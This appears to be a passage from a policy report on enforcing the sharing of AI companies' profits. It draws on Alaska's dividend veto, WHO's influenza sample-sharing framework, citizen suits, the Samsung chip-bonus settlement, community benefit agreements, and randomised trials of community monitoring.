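In 2016 the formula produced an estimated $1.362 billion, which implies about $13 billion of income over five years. The legislature approved the transfer, but Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Each dividend came to $1,022, about half of what residents had expected. The rest of the money stayed in the fund's earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend. Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

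One serving and two former state legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue, which means setting it aside permanently for one purpose. The legislators argued that the 1976 amendment exempted the fund's income from this ban, because it sends that income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They said the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should move automatically and the governor could not veto it. They cited a 1976 legislative report that referred to giving future legislatures "maximum flexibility" over the income.

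In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the exception covered money going into the fund but not money coming out. It found almost no sign that the drafters or voters had intended anything broader, although such a large change to the state's budget would surely have caused debate. The judges wrote that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". One reaction in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* was that governors and legislators could now ignore the formula.

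Dividends have since varied widely. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill on an AI wealth fund list $3,284 for 2022, $1,312 for 2023, $1,702 for 2024 and $1,000 for 2025. The 2022 figure included a one-off payment for energy costs. The 2025 dividend was the same dollar amount as the first one in 1982, but inflation had removed most of its value.

A smaller dividend is not necessarily a misuse of the money, since residents also benefit from schools and roads. But politicians decide the amount each year, even though the law said it would be calculated by a formula.

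### Virus samples in return for vaccines

Under the World Health Organization (WHO)'s Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, companies pay for access to influenza viruses that WHO's laboratory network collects from around the world. Manufacturers use these samples to develop vaccines. Poorer countries supplied samples but often could not afford the vaccines, and in 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu for this reason. WHO's member states agreed on the framework in 2011.

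WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* places two duties on companies. Companies that make influenza vaccines, medicines or tests and use the network pay a yearly contribution. Companies that receive samples of potential pandemic viruses also sign a supply contract. Under this contract, a vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating part of its output during a pandemic, reserving part of it at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

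The framework sets the industry's total contribution at half the cost of running the network, or about $28 million a year by WHO's early estimate. At that rate, companies would have owed about $390 million from 2012 to 2025. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million collected, so companies seem to have paid around nine-tenths of what they owed. This is a rough estimate, because the first year's target was lower and some companies pay late.

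WHO has also signed more than 100 supply contracts, which secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Huvos, in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, calls the framework the "first and only functioning" system of its kind for public health. The cash payments support that claim, but the world has not had an influenza pandemic since the contracts began, so nobody knows whether the vaccines would arrive. Even if a manufacturer were willing to send them, its own government might ban exports, as India restricted exports of Covid vaccines in 2021.

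The framework has much less power over companies that do not need the samples. IFPMA, a trade body for drug companies, and two other industry groups complained that makers of generic antivirals, which produce most of the world's antivirals, sign supply contracts only voluntarily. Companies can sometimes build a virus from its published genetic sequence instead of asking for a sample.

Governments are negotiating a similar system for other pathogens as part of WHO's Pandemic Agreement. They had not finished after their seventh round of talks in July 2026, according to The Microbiologist. IFPMA (2025) wants companies to join voluntarily and then be bound by individual contracts. Each promise would then be enforceable, but a company could choose not to make any.

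### Why the Nagoya Protocol has done less

The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, covers the genetic material of plants, animals and microbes. A company that wants to study a country's genetic resources usually needs that country's consent and must agree on how to share the benefits. Poorer countries have rarely gained much from such agreements, as Wiaterek and Snoeij point out, and there is no central record of what companies owe or have paid.

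The supplying country has to enforce most of these deals alone. A company may take one plant sample, work on it abroad for ten years and sell a product that does not resemble the plant. The country would have to trace that work through foreign laboratories and patent offices. If the country asks for too much at the start, the company may get the same species from a neighbouring country or an old museum collection. The protocol also left unclear whether it covers genetic sequences, which researchers can download without a physical sample.

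South Africa has had more success with rooibos, a plant that farmers grow commercially in only one part of the country. Under a 2019 agreement, the tea industry pays the Khoi and San peoples, whose traditional knowledge it uses, 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive. The first year's payment was about 12 million rand. Buyers cannot easily get rooibos elsewhere, and the levy applies to ordinary sales that a few processors already record.

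### Where an AI rule would have similar leverage

Virus samples give WHO leverage because manufacturers need new ones as the virus changes and have few other sources. Advanced chips offer similar leverage because developers keep buying better ones and only a few companies make them. A government could require payment into a public fund before each large delivery. Data centres also need electricity every day, and a grid operator could connect a new site in stages and withhold the next stage if the owner had not paid.

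Training data gives much less leverage, because a company that has copied a public archive can keep using the copy. A health service would have more leverage if it supplied new records every year and could stop supplying them.

Most countries that have little computing power don't control the chips or data a developer needs. They may be able to offer land and cheap electricity, but a developer can play them off against each other, as companies do with suppliers of genetic material. These countries would do better to agree on a standard contract, as WHO's members did.

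Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries that do control the chips could share the benefits of AI only with countries that follow safety rules, which would encourage more countries to comply. But they warn that powerful states could use the same arrangement to force weaker ones into policies against their interests. An independent body should therefore decide whether a country has met the conditions.

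### Protecting the money from diversion

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's fund but not the dividend. A clause that protected the dividend too would have to contain the formula and state that payment needs no yearly approval. This would give the legislature less flexibility in a crisis. A compromise would be to let two-thirds of the legislature reduce the payment for one year at a time.

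Amending the US Constitution is too difficult to be a realistic plan for an AI fund. Congress could instead pass a permanent appropriation, as it has for Social Security pensions, which go out without a yearly vote. A later Congress could still change the law, but the payments would continue unless it did. The Sanders bill only authorises yearly appropriations, so the public would receive nothing until Congress voted to appropriate the money.

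Cuts are easy to notice when money is paid directly to individuals. Every Alaskan could see that the 2016 dividend was about $1,000 short, while few Missourians would know how much tobacco money their state had spent on prevention. But individual payments don't fund things people need to buy together, such as a disease-prevention programme. A fund meant to do both could set a fixed share for each.

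Published accounts should track the money until it reaches the beneficiaries. NAAG's record lists each state's receipts to the cent, but campaigners have to work out what the states spent on prevention. An AI fund could publish what companies owed, what they paid, what reached the beneficiaries and what the fund still held. It should also list any borrowing against future payments, though banning such borrowing would be better.

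Independent trustees help only if they control the payments. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation invests the fund's money, but it cannot pay dividends without the legislature's approval. Truth Initiative's directors, by contrast, could spend the foundation's money on the work it was set up to do. Trustees of an AI fund would need similar authority, a legal duty to the beneficiaries, and terms long enough to outlast the government that appointed them.

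Somebody outside the fund must also be able to object. The tobacco settlement gives enforcement rights to the states, which spend the money, and to the companies, which gain nothing by policing state budgets. In Alaska, legislators sued but lost because the constitution allowed the cut. A right to sue is therefore little use unless the rule also specifies what the recipient must do with the money. Members of the public would also need standing to sue.

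If a government misuses the money, it would be safer to make the company keep paying, with the money held in escrow until the fund corrects its accounts, than to let the company stop. The NPM disputes are a strong argument against letting it stop, because they show how long companies and states can argue when a payment depends on the government's own conduct.

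## Legal powers for affected people

A government that misspends the public's share of AI profits is unlikely to sue itself, and officials who have grown close to a company may not enforce the rules against it. One remedy is participatory enforcement, in which affected people monitor, complain, sue, bargain or vote, either alongside a public authority or instead of one. These people have a direct interest in the result, but companies and governments can ignore them unless the law gives them some power.

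### A third party at the table

The best-known theoretical case comes from Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion makes regulatory capture harder, but it also loses much of the cooperation that builds up when the same people deal with each other for years. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead give a public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, three powers:

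- It sees all the information that the regulator has.
- It has a seat when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite developed the idea in a 1992 book, which uses game theory to explain why this makes capture harder. Suppose a company is cheating. Leniency by the regulator is worth 4 to the company and 1 to the public, while enforcement is worth 2 to each, so an official who cares only about the public will enforce the rule.

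The official now gives weight α to the company's interests and 1 − α to the public's. Leniency is then worth 4α + (1 − α) = 1 + 3α to the official, while enforcement is still worth 2. The official therefore becomes lenient once α exceeds one third, so the company does not have to win the official over completely.

If other groups can sue as well as the regulator, a company seeking leniency has to win them over too. Suppose leniency is worth $50 million to the company, and winning over the regulator or any one group costs $10 million. The company gains by capturing a regulator that acts alone, but capturing the regulator and five groups would cost $60 million, more than the leniency is worth. A single group that refuses can also make all the other spending useless.

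The cost argument is weaker when as much money is at stake as in AI. The invented company with the $30 billion licence fee cut its levy by $6 billion a year, enough to win over hundreds of groups at $10 million each. Competition for the group's seat is better protection. Ayres and Braithwaite want members to be able to vote out a leader who has sold out, and rival groups to be able to take over the role.

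They do not want officials to ignore companies' interests altogether. An official who gives some weight to a company's costs is less likely to insist on an expensive step that achieves nothing.

### When the group is the problem

A company can capture a group, just as it can capture a regulator, for example by funding it. Competition for the seat helps only if members can find out what their representatives agreed to, and AI companies would want most of that information kept secret. A sensible compromise would be to publish totals, such as the profit a company declared and the amount the regulator disputed, and let only the group's representatives see the contracts.

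The group may also speak for few of the people it claims to represent. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that no objective test separates public from private interests, and they would let groups compete to represent the public. Their paper mentions two ways to choose between the groups. Political parties could name their preferred groups in election programmes, or every citizen could receive a voucher that directs public money to a group. Corporate tax is a hard case because there may be no obvious group to represent taxpayers, which is a serious gap for a sharing rule that works like a tax.

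Some groups may punish too readily, because a public fight attracts donations and members. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups pursue symbolic victories when they have no chance of real ones, and that a group with good information will make fewer false accusations. The evidence they had was mixed. The political scientist John Scholz studied workplace-safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and poor enforcement may itself cause complaints.

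A later critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal underrates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical", so it is better read as a design to test than as proof that it works.

### The available powers

A law or contract can grant one of these powers without the others.

| Power | What it needs | Main weakness |
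|---|---|---|
| Third-party right under a contract | Wording that lets an outsider enforce the promise | The company can refuse to include it |
| Citizen suit | A statute that allows it, evidence of a breach and, in US federal courts, standing | Lawsuits are slow, and fines usually go to the government |
| Complaint to an ombudsman | An independent office that can demand records | The body at fault may be free to reject the findings |
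| Seat on a fund's board | A vote and access to the accounts | Other members can outvote the representative |
| Collective bargaining | Workers whom the company cannot easily replace | People outside the bargaining group may get nothing |

An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints, usually at no charge, so the office suits people with small claims. Ombudsmen's powers vary. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can make a bank pay compensation if the customer accepts its decision. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, which investigates government departments, can only recommend. In March 2024 it recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 to women whom the government had told too late that their pension age was rising. That December the government apologised for the delay but refused to pay. An ombudsman for an AI fund should therefore have the power to order payment.

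A board seat lets affected people object before an AI fund spends money. British law generally requires workplace pension schemes to let members nominate at least a third of the trustees. These trustees cannot stop a bad decision with a third of the votes, but they can see the accounts and have a legal duty to the members. An AI fund could require a larger majority for any change to how it pays beneficiaries, which would let a minority of the board block attempts to divert the money.

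### Enforcing someone else's contract

A contract normally binds only the parties that signed it. In England, a 1999 law lets a third party enforce a term if the contract says so. The third party can also enforce a term meant to benefit it, unless the contract shows that the signatories did not intend it to have that right. The contract must identify the third party by name, class or description. A Windfall Clause could therefore give enforcement rights to "every registered charity that the Distributor has agreed to fund".

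American courts let a contract's intended beneficiaries sue to enforce it, but not people who would merely gain if the parties kept their promises. They are especially reluctant to let members of the public enforce a company's contract with the government. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug makers had signed agreements with the federal government that limited the prices they charged certain clinics. The county, which ran such clinics in California, said the companies had overcharged them. The Supreme Court did not let it sue under the agreements, because they only repeated duties in a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue.

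The case closely resembles the position of universities that are owed reserved compute under a data-centre licence. If neither the statute nor the licence includes an explicit right to sue, the universities may have to depend on the licensing authority even when an operator plainly overcharges them.

If a company owed $10 to each of 300 million people, it would owe $3 billion, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $10. A class action could combine the claims, but it would be simpler for one body to sue for everyone, as the Distributor would under a Windfall Clause.

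### Why citizens often cannot sue in US federal court

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. In a US federal court, the claimant must show a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A citizen who complains only that the government has broken the law or wasted tax money usually fails this test because every other citizen has the same complaint.

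The rule that plaintiffs must show an actual or imminent injury comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot abolish it by statute. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue over a breach. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court still rejected a claim by environmentalists who hoped to see endangered animals abroad some day but had no definite plans to travel.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the test to a lawsuit against a company. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period the case covered. The court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false reports, because the other 6,332 had not shown that the error harmed them.

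Congress can create rights whose loss counts as an injury. If a statute requires a fund to pay every adult $1,000 by 1 July, an adult who receives nothing has lost $1,000. A citizen who thinks the fund has wasted money has no comparable loss if the statute only requires it to "promote public health". The statute must also let people sue the fund, because the federal government can't be sued unless Congress consents.

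A right to information can also help. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over financial information that they believed the law required a political organisation to disclose. An AI statute could similarly give citizens a right to see a fund's accounts. The accounts could give an ombudsman or a state attorney general the evidence to act, though disclosure itself would not recover any money.

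A contract can create a debt to a named person, who would then normally have standing to sue for the money. But a contract cannot make a federal court hear a claim from someone who has lost nothing. State courts follow their own rules on standing, and some accept claims that a federal court would reject. Congress could also give a public-interest group the right to take part in a regulator's negotiations, even if the group could not sue in federal court.

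### Citizen suits against polluters

US environmental law offers the longest record of citizens enforcing rules against companies. The Clean Water Act of 1972 works like this:

1. A factory or sewage works measures its discharges and files regular reports, which are public.
2. A citizen or group that finds a breach gives the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice.
3. If the authorities are already pursuing the breach diligently in court, the citizen cannot bring a separate suit.
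4. Otherwise, the citizen can ask a federal court to order compliance and impose a fine for each day of violation.
5. The fine goes to the US Treasury, but the court can make the polluter pay the citizen's legal costs.

Environmental organisations bring most of these suits, since individuals rarely have the money or expertise. Their targets include private factories and towns that run sewage works. The organisations have preferred water cases because a company's own reports often prove the breach. The same approach would work for an AI rule only if companies had to publish something comparable, such as the number of chips at each site.

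A successful suit can still leave the polluter better off. Friends of the Earth and other groups sued Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina, after it exceeded its mercury limit hundreds of times. Local people had standing because they had stopped using the river for fear of pollution. The trial court found that Laidlaw had gained about $1.09 million by not complying, but fined it only $405,800. The judge treated the legal costs Laidlaw would have to pay as part of the deterrent.

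Large companies can prolong a case for many years. Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in 2010 under a similar provision of the Clean Air Act over thousands of violations at its complex in Baytown, Texas. After several appeals, a full federal appeals court upheld a $14.25 million fine in December 2024, an amount ExxonMobil earned in less than four hours that year. The judge had based the fine on what the company saved by delaying improvements, so the fine cancelled that saving but added little to offset the chance that nobody would sue.

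Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that citizen suits were concentrated in a few parts of the country, often where environmental politics were already strong. Elsewhere, people who live beside a neglected plant may have no group to act for them. The Supreme Court has held that citizens cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are entirely in the past. A similar limit in an AI rule would prevent people from suing over one-off breaches, such as moving a model abroad.

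There is less evidence on whether citizen suits improve compliance in general. Groups choose bad polluters to sue, so simply comparing those plants with others would be misleading. Langpap and Shimshack (2010) found that public authorities inspected less where citizens brought suits, though they did not reduce sanctions. An AI regulator that allowed citizen suits should therefore keep its own inspection budget, or the suits may merely replace some of its work.

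### The Korean chipmakers' bonuses

Workers in South Korea have won a share of AI-driven profits by threatening to strike. Demand for memory chips for AI data centres has sharply raised profits at Samsung Electronics and its rival SK hynix. In September 2025 SK hynix averted a strike by removing its cap on bonuses and promising workers 10 per cent of operating profit, according to *South Korea*, an article on a Marxist website that strongly supported the workers.

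Samsung's unions then asked for a fixed formula too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Firms need not bargain over profit-linked bonuses, Labor Ministry says* reports that they demanded 15 per cent of operating profit and an end to Samsung's cap on individual bonuses, which was half of a worker's yearly salary. *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance* (Lim, 2026) reports that the initial demand was 20 per cent and that 93.1 per cent of those who voted in March 2026 approved a strike.

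The unions planned to stop work for 18 days. Their leader, Choi Seung-ho, told a rally that this would cost Samsung 18 trillion won in operating profit (권, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장*, 2026). The government also had reason to want a deal, because Samsung accounts for about an eighth of South Korea's economic output and memory chips make up about 35 per cent of the country's exports (ARY News, *Samsung workers approve massive bonus deal after big AI profits*, 2026). After official mediation failed, the labour minister took over the talks, and the two sides agreed on 20 May, hours before the strike was due to begin.

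The settlement lasts ten years and depends on performance targets. Each year it gives workers in the chip division shares worth 10.5 per cent of the division's operating profit and cash worth 1.5 per cent. ARY News reports that about 78,000 of Samsung's 125,000 employees in South Korea could each receive roughly $370,000 for 2026, based on a market forecast of profit. More than 73 per cent of the union members who voted approved the deal.

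Employees who make phones, televisions and appliances received a payment of 6 million won, roughly 1 per cent of the largest chip bonuses. Choi told parliament in October that he would consider, in the 2027 negotiations, what affiliates and subcontractors had contributed.

A smaller union that represents many of the non-chip workers had left the joint bargaining team on 4 May, and the main union then excluded the smaller union's members from the vote. A court refused to suspend the agreement. It calculated that about 59 per cent would still have favoured the agreement even if all of the roughly 12,000 excluded members had voted no (세계일보, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*). In August the smaller union complained to a labour commission that the main union had broken its duty to represent all workers fairly (강, 2026, *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*).

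The split also weakened Choi's union, despite its victory. Thousands of members left, and because its membership fell below half of Samsung's domestic workforce, it was no longer the only union that could negotiate with management, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung union leader's $34 billion bonus victory turns to bitterness*.

In September the labour ministry issued guidelines that would make such a strike much harder. Companies may still agree to pay workers a percentage of profit, but they no longer have to negotiate over it, and unions cannot gain the legal right to strike for it through the usual mediation process. The ministry argues that interest, tax and dividends must also come out of operating profit, so workers should not have first claim on it. Unions can still demand a fixed sum or a pay rise.

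The minister said the planned Samsung strike would have been illegal under these guidelines. *‘N% 성과급’은 파업 못한다* (김, 2026) points out that the guidelines do not bind the courts, so the minister may be too confident. One of the two national union federations also objected that linking bonuses to published accounts makes them more transparent, and that without this link unions would have to demand a new amount every year.

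The Samsung workers created a new claim on profits rather than enforcing an existing one, so their example is weak evidence that affected people can enforce a sharing rule. But their agreement should be easier to enforce than many such rules, because it states a percentage and the workers can compare their bonuses with the profit that Samsung reports for the division.

Samsung workers' leverage came from skills the company could not quickly replace. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have no labour to withhold, and neither do most citizens. A senior South Korean official has suggested a "national dividend" paid from the extra tax revenue from AI, which could reach people without a strong union. But they would need a statutory right to the money, because they could not strike for it.

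### Community benefit agreements

People who live near a planned data centre can oppose its permits, which gives them leverage over the developer. In a community benefit agreement, the developer makes promises on things like jobs, noise, water use or local funding in return for residents' support. The city of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated one in 2025 with the developers of two data-centre sites. When a city signs the agreement, residents may be unable to enforce it themselves unless it gives them that right.

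Data-centre agreements are too recent to have a long enforcement record, but an older property project shows what can go wrong. In 2005 the developer Forest City Ratner signed an agreement with eight community groups for Atlantic Yards, a plan for a sports arena and thousands of apartments in Brooklyn, New York. The agreement called for an independent monitor to check whether the developer kept its promises. The arena opened in 2012, but the developer never hired the monitor. Some of the groups also depended on the developer's money. One of them, the housing organisation ACORN, accepted a $1 million loan and a $500,000 grant from Forest City Ratner in 2008.

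Other local groups threatened to sue over delays to the affordable housing. In 2014 they won a separate commitment that the developer would finish 2,250 affordable apartments by May 2025 or pay $2,000 a month for each unfinished one. When the deadline passed, 876 were unfinished, which implied a penalty of about $1.75 million a month. The state authority in charge of the project held off collecting the money while it negotiated with a new developer.

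The 2014 commitment had a clear trigger and a fixed penalty, but it left collection to an authority that wanted the project to continue. A data-centre agreement should instead let a named residents' group collect the penalty. The developer should also pay for the monitor before it receives its first permit, through a fund it does not control. The city could refuse permission for each new stage until the developer has kept its earlier promises. That would preserve some of the residents' bargaining power after construction begins, whereas the Brooklyn groups lost most of theirs once the arena was open.

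## Field trials of monitoring by affected people

A right to complain or sue changes what a company does only if people use it and somebody responds. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials. They assigned help with monitoring to communities by lottery, so later differences between communities are probably due to that help. The trials covered village roads, rural clinics, subsidised rice, shared forests and water, and polluting factories. None involved an AI company, so their value for AI rules depends on why monitoring worked in some places and failed in others.

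### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared checks by government auditors with checks by villagers. The trial covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800. The local project team could steal some of it by billing for more rock than it bought, or by claiming wages for people who had worked unpaid.

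To measure the theft, engineers dug samples out of each finished road, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about pay. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent. On average, about 24 per cent of the money was missing, though that figure depends on how much sand and rock builders normally lose.

Before construction began, 283 villages learned that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. The other 325 faced the usual chance of about 4 per cent. A separate draw decided how much villagers took part in the meetings where the project team accounted for its spending:

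- In 199 villages, the researchers handed out 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting.
- In 202 villages, they attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations and had the answers read out at the meeting.
- In 207 villages, they did neither.

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending on the roads from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent. That is a fall of 8.5 percentage points, but the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well (the 95 per cent confidence interval) runs from almost nothing to about 17 points. The result was somewhat clearer when Olken included smaller structures such as culverts.

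Invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or roughly 40 per cent, but missing spending fell by only 2.1 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that invitations reduced theft overall, but it can't rule out an effect as large as that of the audits.

Invitations reduced missing wage payments by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation, but hardly changed the amount of missing materials. Materials made up more than two-thirds of the cost of a road, so total losses barely changed. Olken argues that workers came to the meetings and defended their own pay, whereas the whole village shared the loss when a road got too little rock, and each person could leave the complaining to someone else.

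The comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points when village schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, missing spending did not fall, and the answers were more favourable to the project. The heads were connected to the village government and seem to have given the forms to its supporters.

Audits had limits too. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but these were usually poor paperwork and rarely proof of theft. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check.

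The audits also relied on villagers, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Criminal charges were rare, so the main threats were shame and lost votes. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, when villagers could use their votes to punish misconduct the auditors had found.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Björkman and Svensson (2009) reported much better results from a trial at 50 rural clinics in Uganda. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* calls the trial a landmark. At half of the clinics, local organisations gave residents and staff a report card on the clinic's performance, met with each group separately, and then brought the two together to agree on improvements. A year later, residents near these clinics monitored the staff more closely and used the clinics more than people near the comparison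 clinics did. Deaths of children under five were about a third lower, although an estimate from so few clinics is imprecise.

The report cards seem to have been essential. In a later experiment, the researchers held similar meetings without information on the clinic's performance and found no effect on the quality of care or on health. The two experiments together covered 75 clinics, according to J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*.

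In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tested a programme that copied the 2009 one as closely as possible. Their main comparison covers 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. A random draw within each district decided which centres took part in the programme. About 100 people attended the average community meeting, and organisers returned every six months to check on progress.

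After 20 months, the quality of treatment was 0.07 standard deviations higher at the centres in the programme (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Patients were slightly more satisfied, and the centres were less likely to have run out of important medicines. But citizens did not monitor the staff more, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.06 standard deviations. On average, use of the centres did not increase and children's health did not improve.

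### Why the clinic results differ

Raffler and colleagues point to how bad conditions were at the start. The table uses their comparison of six health trials, including how many children in each country or state died before age five.

| Trial and starting year | Child deaths per 1,000 births | Did citizens apply more pressure? | Did people use clinics more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No |
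| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes |

People used clinics more in the places with the highest child mortality. The 2014 Ugandan trial fits this pattern, because child deaths fell around the centres where they had been most common. Getting more sick children to a clinic can save more lives where few go than where most already do.

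This explains the health gains better than it explains citizens' pressure on staff. Conditions in Sierra Leone were even worse than in Uganda in 2004, yet citizens there did not press staff harder. The 2009 result on pressure is the only one of its kind in the table, and it may be partly due to chance because the trial was small.

The larger trial also suggests why it is hard to put pressure on clinic staff. Residents could not discipline or dismiss a nurse, and when medicines ran out they could not easily tell whether staff had stolen them or the government had failed to send them. Where local officials, who oversaw the staff and could punish them, attended the meetings, the gain in treatment quality was nearly twice as large. The officials were not randomly assigned to meetings, so something other than their presence may explain the larger gain.

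The small number of people reached is a less convincing explanation. Fewer than 20 per cent of households in the programme's villages had heard of the meetings, but the 2009 programme also involved only a small part of each community.

### Telling people exactly what they are owed

Monitoring has worked better when each person could check their own entitlement. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) studied an Indonesian programme that sold subsidised rice to poor households. Local officials often supplied too little rice or charged too much for it. In a trial in more than 550 villages, the government mailed cards with information about the programme to eligible households in randomly chosen villages. Eligible households in those villages received 26 per cent more subsidy than those in the comparison villages. Cards that stated the official price worked better than cards that left it out.

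The evidence suggests the cards helped people bargain with officials. A household with a card knew what it should receive and pay, and it kept whatever it gained by complaining. This matches the wage result from Java, but on a larger scale, and it is the best evidence that people could help enforce an AI dividend.

### Forests, water and factories

*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) combined trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The researchers introduced monitoring of a shared resource in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring during the year-long programme. On average, people in the 400 communities used less of the resource, knew more about it and were more satisfied with it, but the effects were modest.

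The monitors had tools as well as encouragement. According to UMBC, an American university, those in Brazil used sensors to measure water levels in wells, and those in Peru received monthly satellite alerts about new deforestation through a phone app. The source of the damage varied. Where communities overused their own water, better information could change behaviour without punishment. But EGAP's brief of the same title notes that outsiders threatened the forests in Peru and industrial pollution threatened the water in China. An average across such different settings can't show how well monitoring restrains a company.

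Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested that more directly in a nationwide trial in China, where large polluters must publish emissions readings from automatic sensors. When a company broke the limit, the researchers chose at random whether volunteers would complain, and whether publicly or privately. Public complaints to the regulator on social media substantially reduced later violations and emissions, while private complaints had a smaller effect. When the researchers added "likes" and shares to the public posts, regulators made more effort.

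Of these trials, this one is the closest to enforcing an AI rule, because ordinary people acted against companies. Unlike the Ugandan patients, they had a sensor reading that already showed the breach, so nobody had to argue about whose fault it was, and a regulator that could punish the company. Published figures on a data centre's chips and power use would take more skill to interpret than a reading above a legal limit.

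### The conditions Ostrom found

Villagers have monitored each other for centuries without researchers' involvement. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected long-lasting examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and compared them with failures. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who sent too many and kept half of each fine. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot could see at once if someone else had taken it, and lost part of the day's catch if he ignored the breach.

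In both places, monitoring took little effort because people could do it as part of their ordinary work, and it benefited whoever did it. Ostrom drew eight conditions from such cases. The table applies them to AI rules.

| Ostrom's condition | Does it hold for AI rules? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who has rights and to what | Yes, if the law names the people and the amount |
| Rules suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Possible for a data centre's agreement with its neighbours, harder for a national levy |
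| People affected by the rules can help change them | Partly, through local bargaining, but only through elections for a national rule |
| Monitors are users or answer to users | Only if the law gives them a role |
| Penalties start small and grow | Yes, but a regulator has to impose them |
| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | Possible with an ombudsman, unlikely in court |
| The government accepts the users' right to organise | Usually, in democracies |
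| Large systems have several connected levels | Possible, if local groups can take a case to a national regulator |

A law could therefore supply several of the conditions, but it could not easily recreate the relationship behind them. The farmers of Törbel were roughly equal, used the same pasture and expected to live beside each other for life. A farmer who watched a neighbour this summer could expect the neighbour to watch him next summer. An AI company has no such relationship with the citizens it owes money to, and it knows far more than they do.

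Ostrom's evidence has a different weakness from the trials, because she studied communities that had created their own rules. Whatever helped them do so, such as trust or a good leader, may also have protected the resource. The six-country trials partly reduce this doubt, because outsiders introduced the monitoring and it still had some effect.

Local monitoring can also fail if no one with authority supports it. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) found that fishing communities' own rules were less robust without links to higher levels of government. A residents' group that finds a data centre breaking its promises would likewise need a city or regulator willing to act.

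An early success makes people more willing to take on this work. Villages around Velondriake in Madagascar first closed octopus grounds for short periods, which cost little and soon improved catches. They later banned destructive fishing methods and set up six permanent reserves that they enforced themselves, according to *Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures*. An agreement with a data centre could similarly start with promises that residents can check within months, such as local hiring, before moving on to promises that take ten years.

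### When people could help enforce AI rules

The trials suggest that affected people can help enforce any AI rule only if they can see the breach, each stand to gain enough to act on it, and can reach someone with the power to punish. They also need protection if the company can retaliate.

| Breach | Can people see it? | Does each gain enough to act? | Who could punish it? | Who risks retaliation? |
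|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid dividend | Yes, if the amount is fixed | Yes | An ombudsman or court | Hardly anyone |
| Broken local promises by a data centre | Noise and jobs yes, water use only with a meter | Close neighbours do | The city, through permits | Groups that the developer funds |
| Reserved compute not delivered | Yes | Yes | The licensing authority | Universities that need the operator |
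| False transfer prices | No | No | The tax authority | Staff who report them |
| Forbidden use of chips | Rarely | Rivals might | The regulator | Staff and customers |

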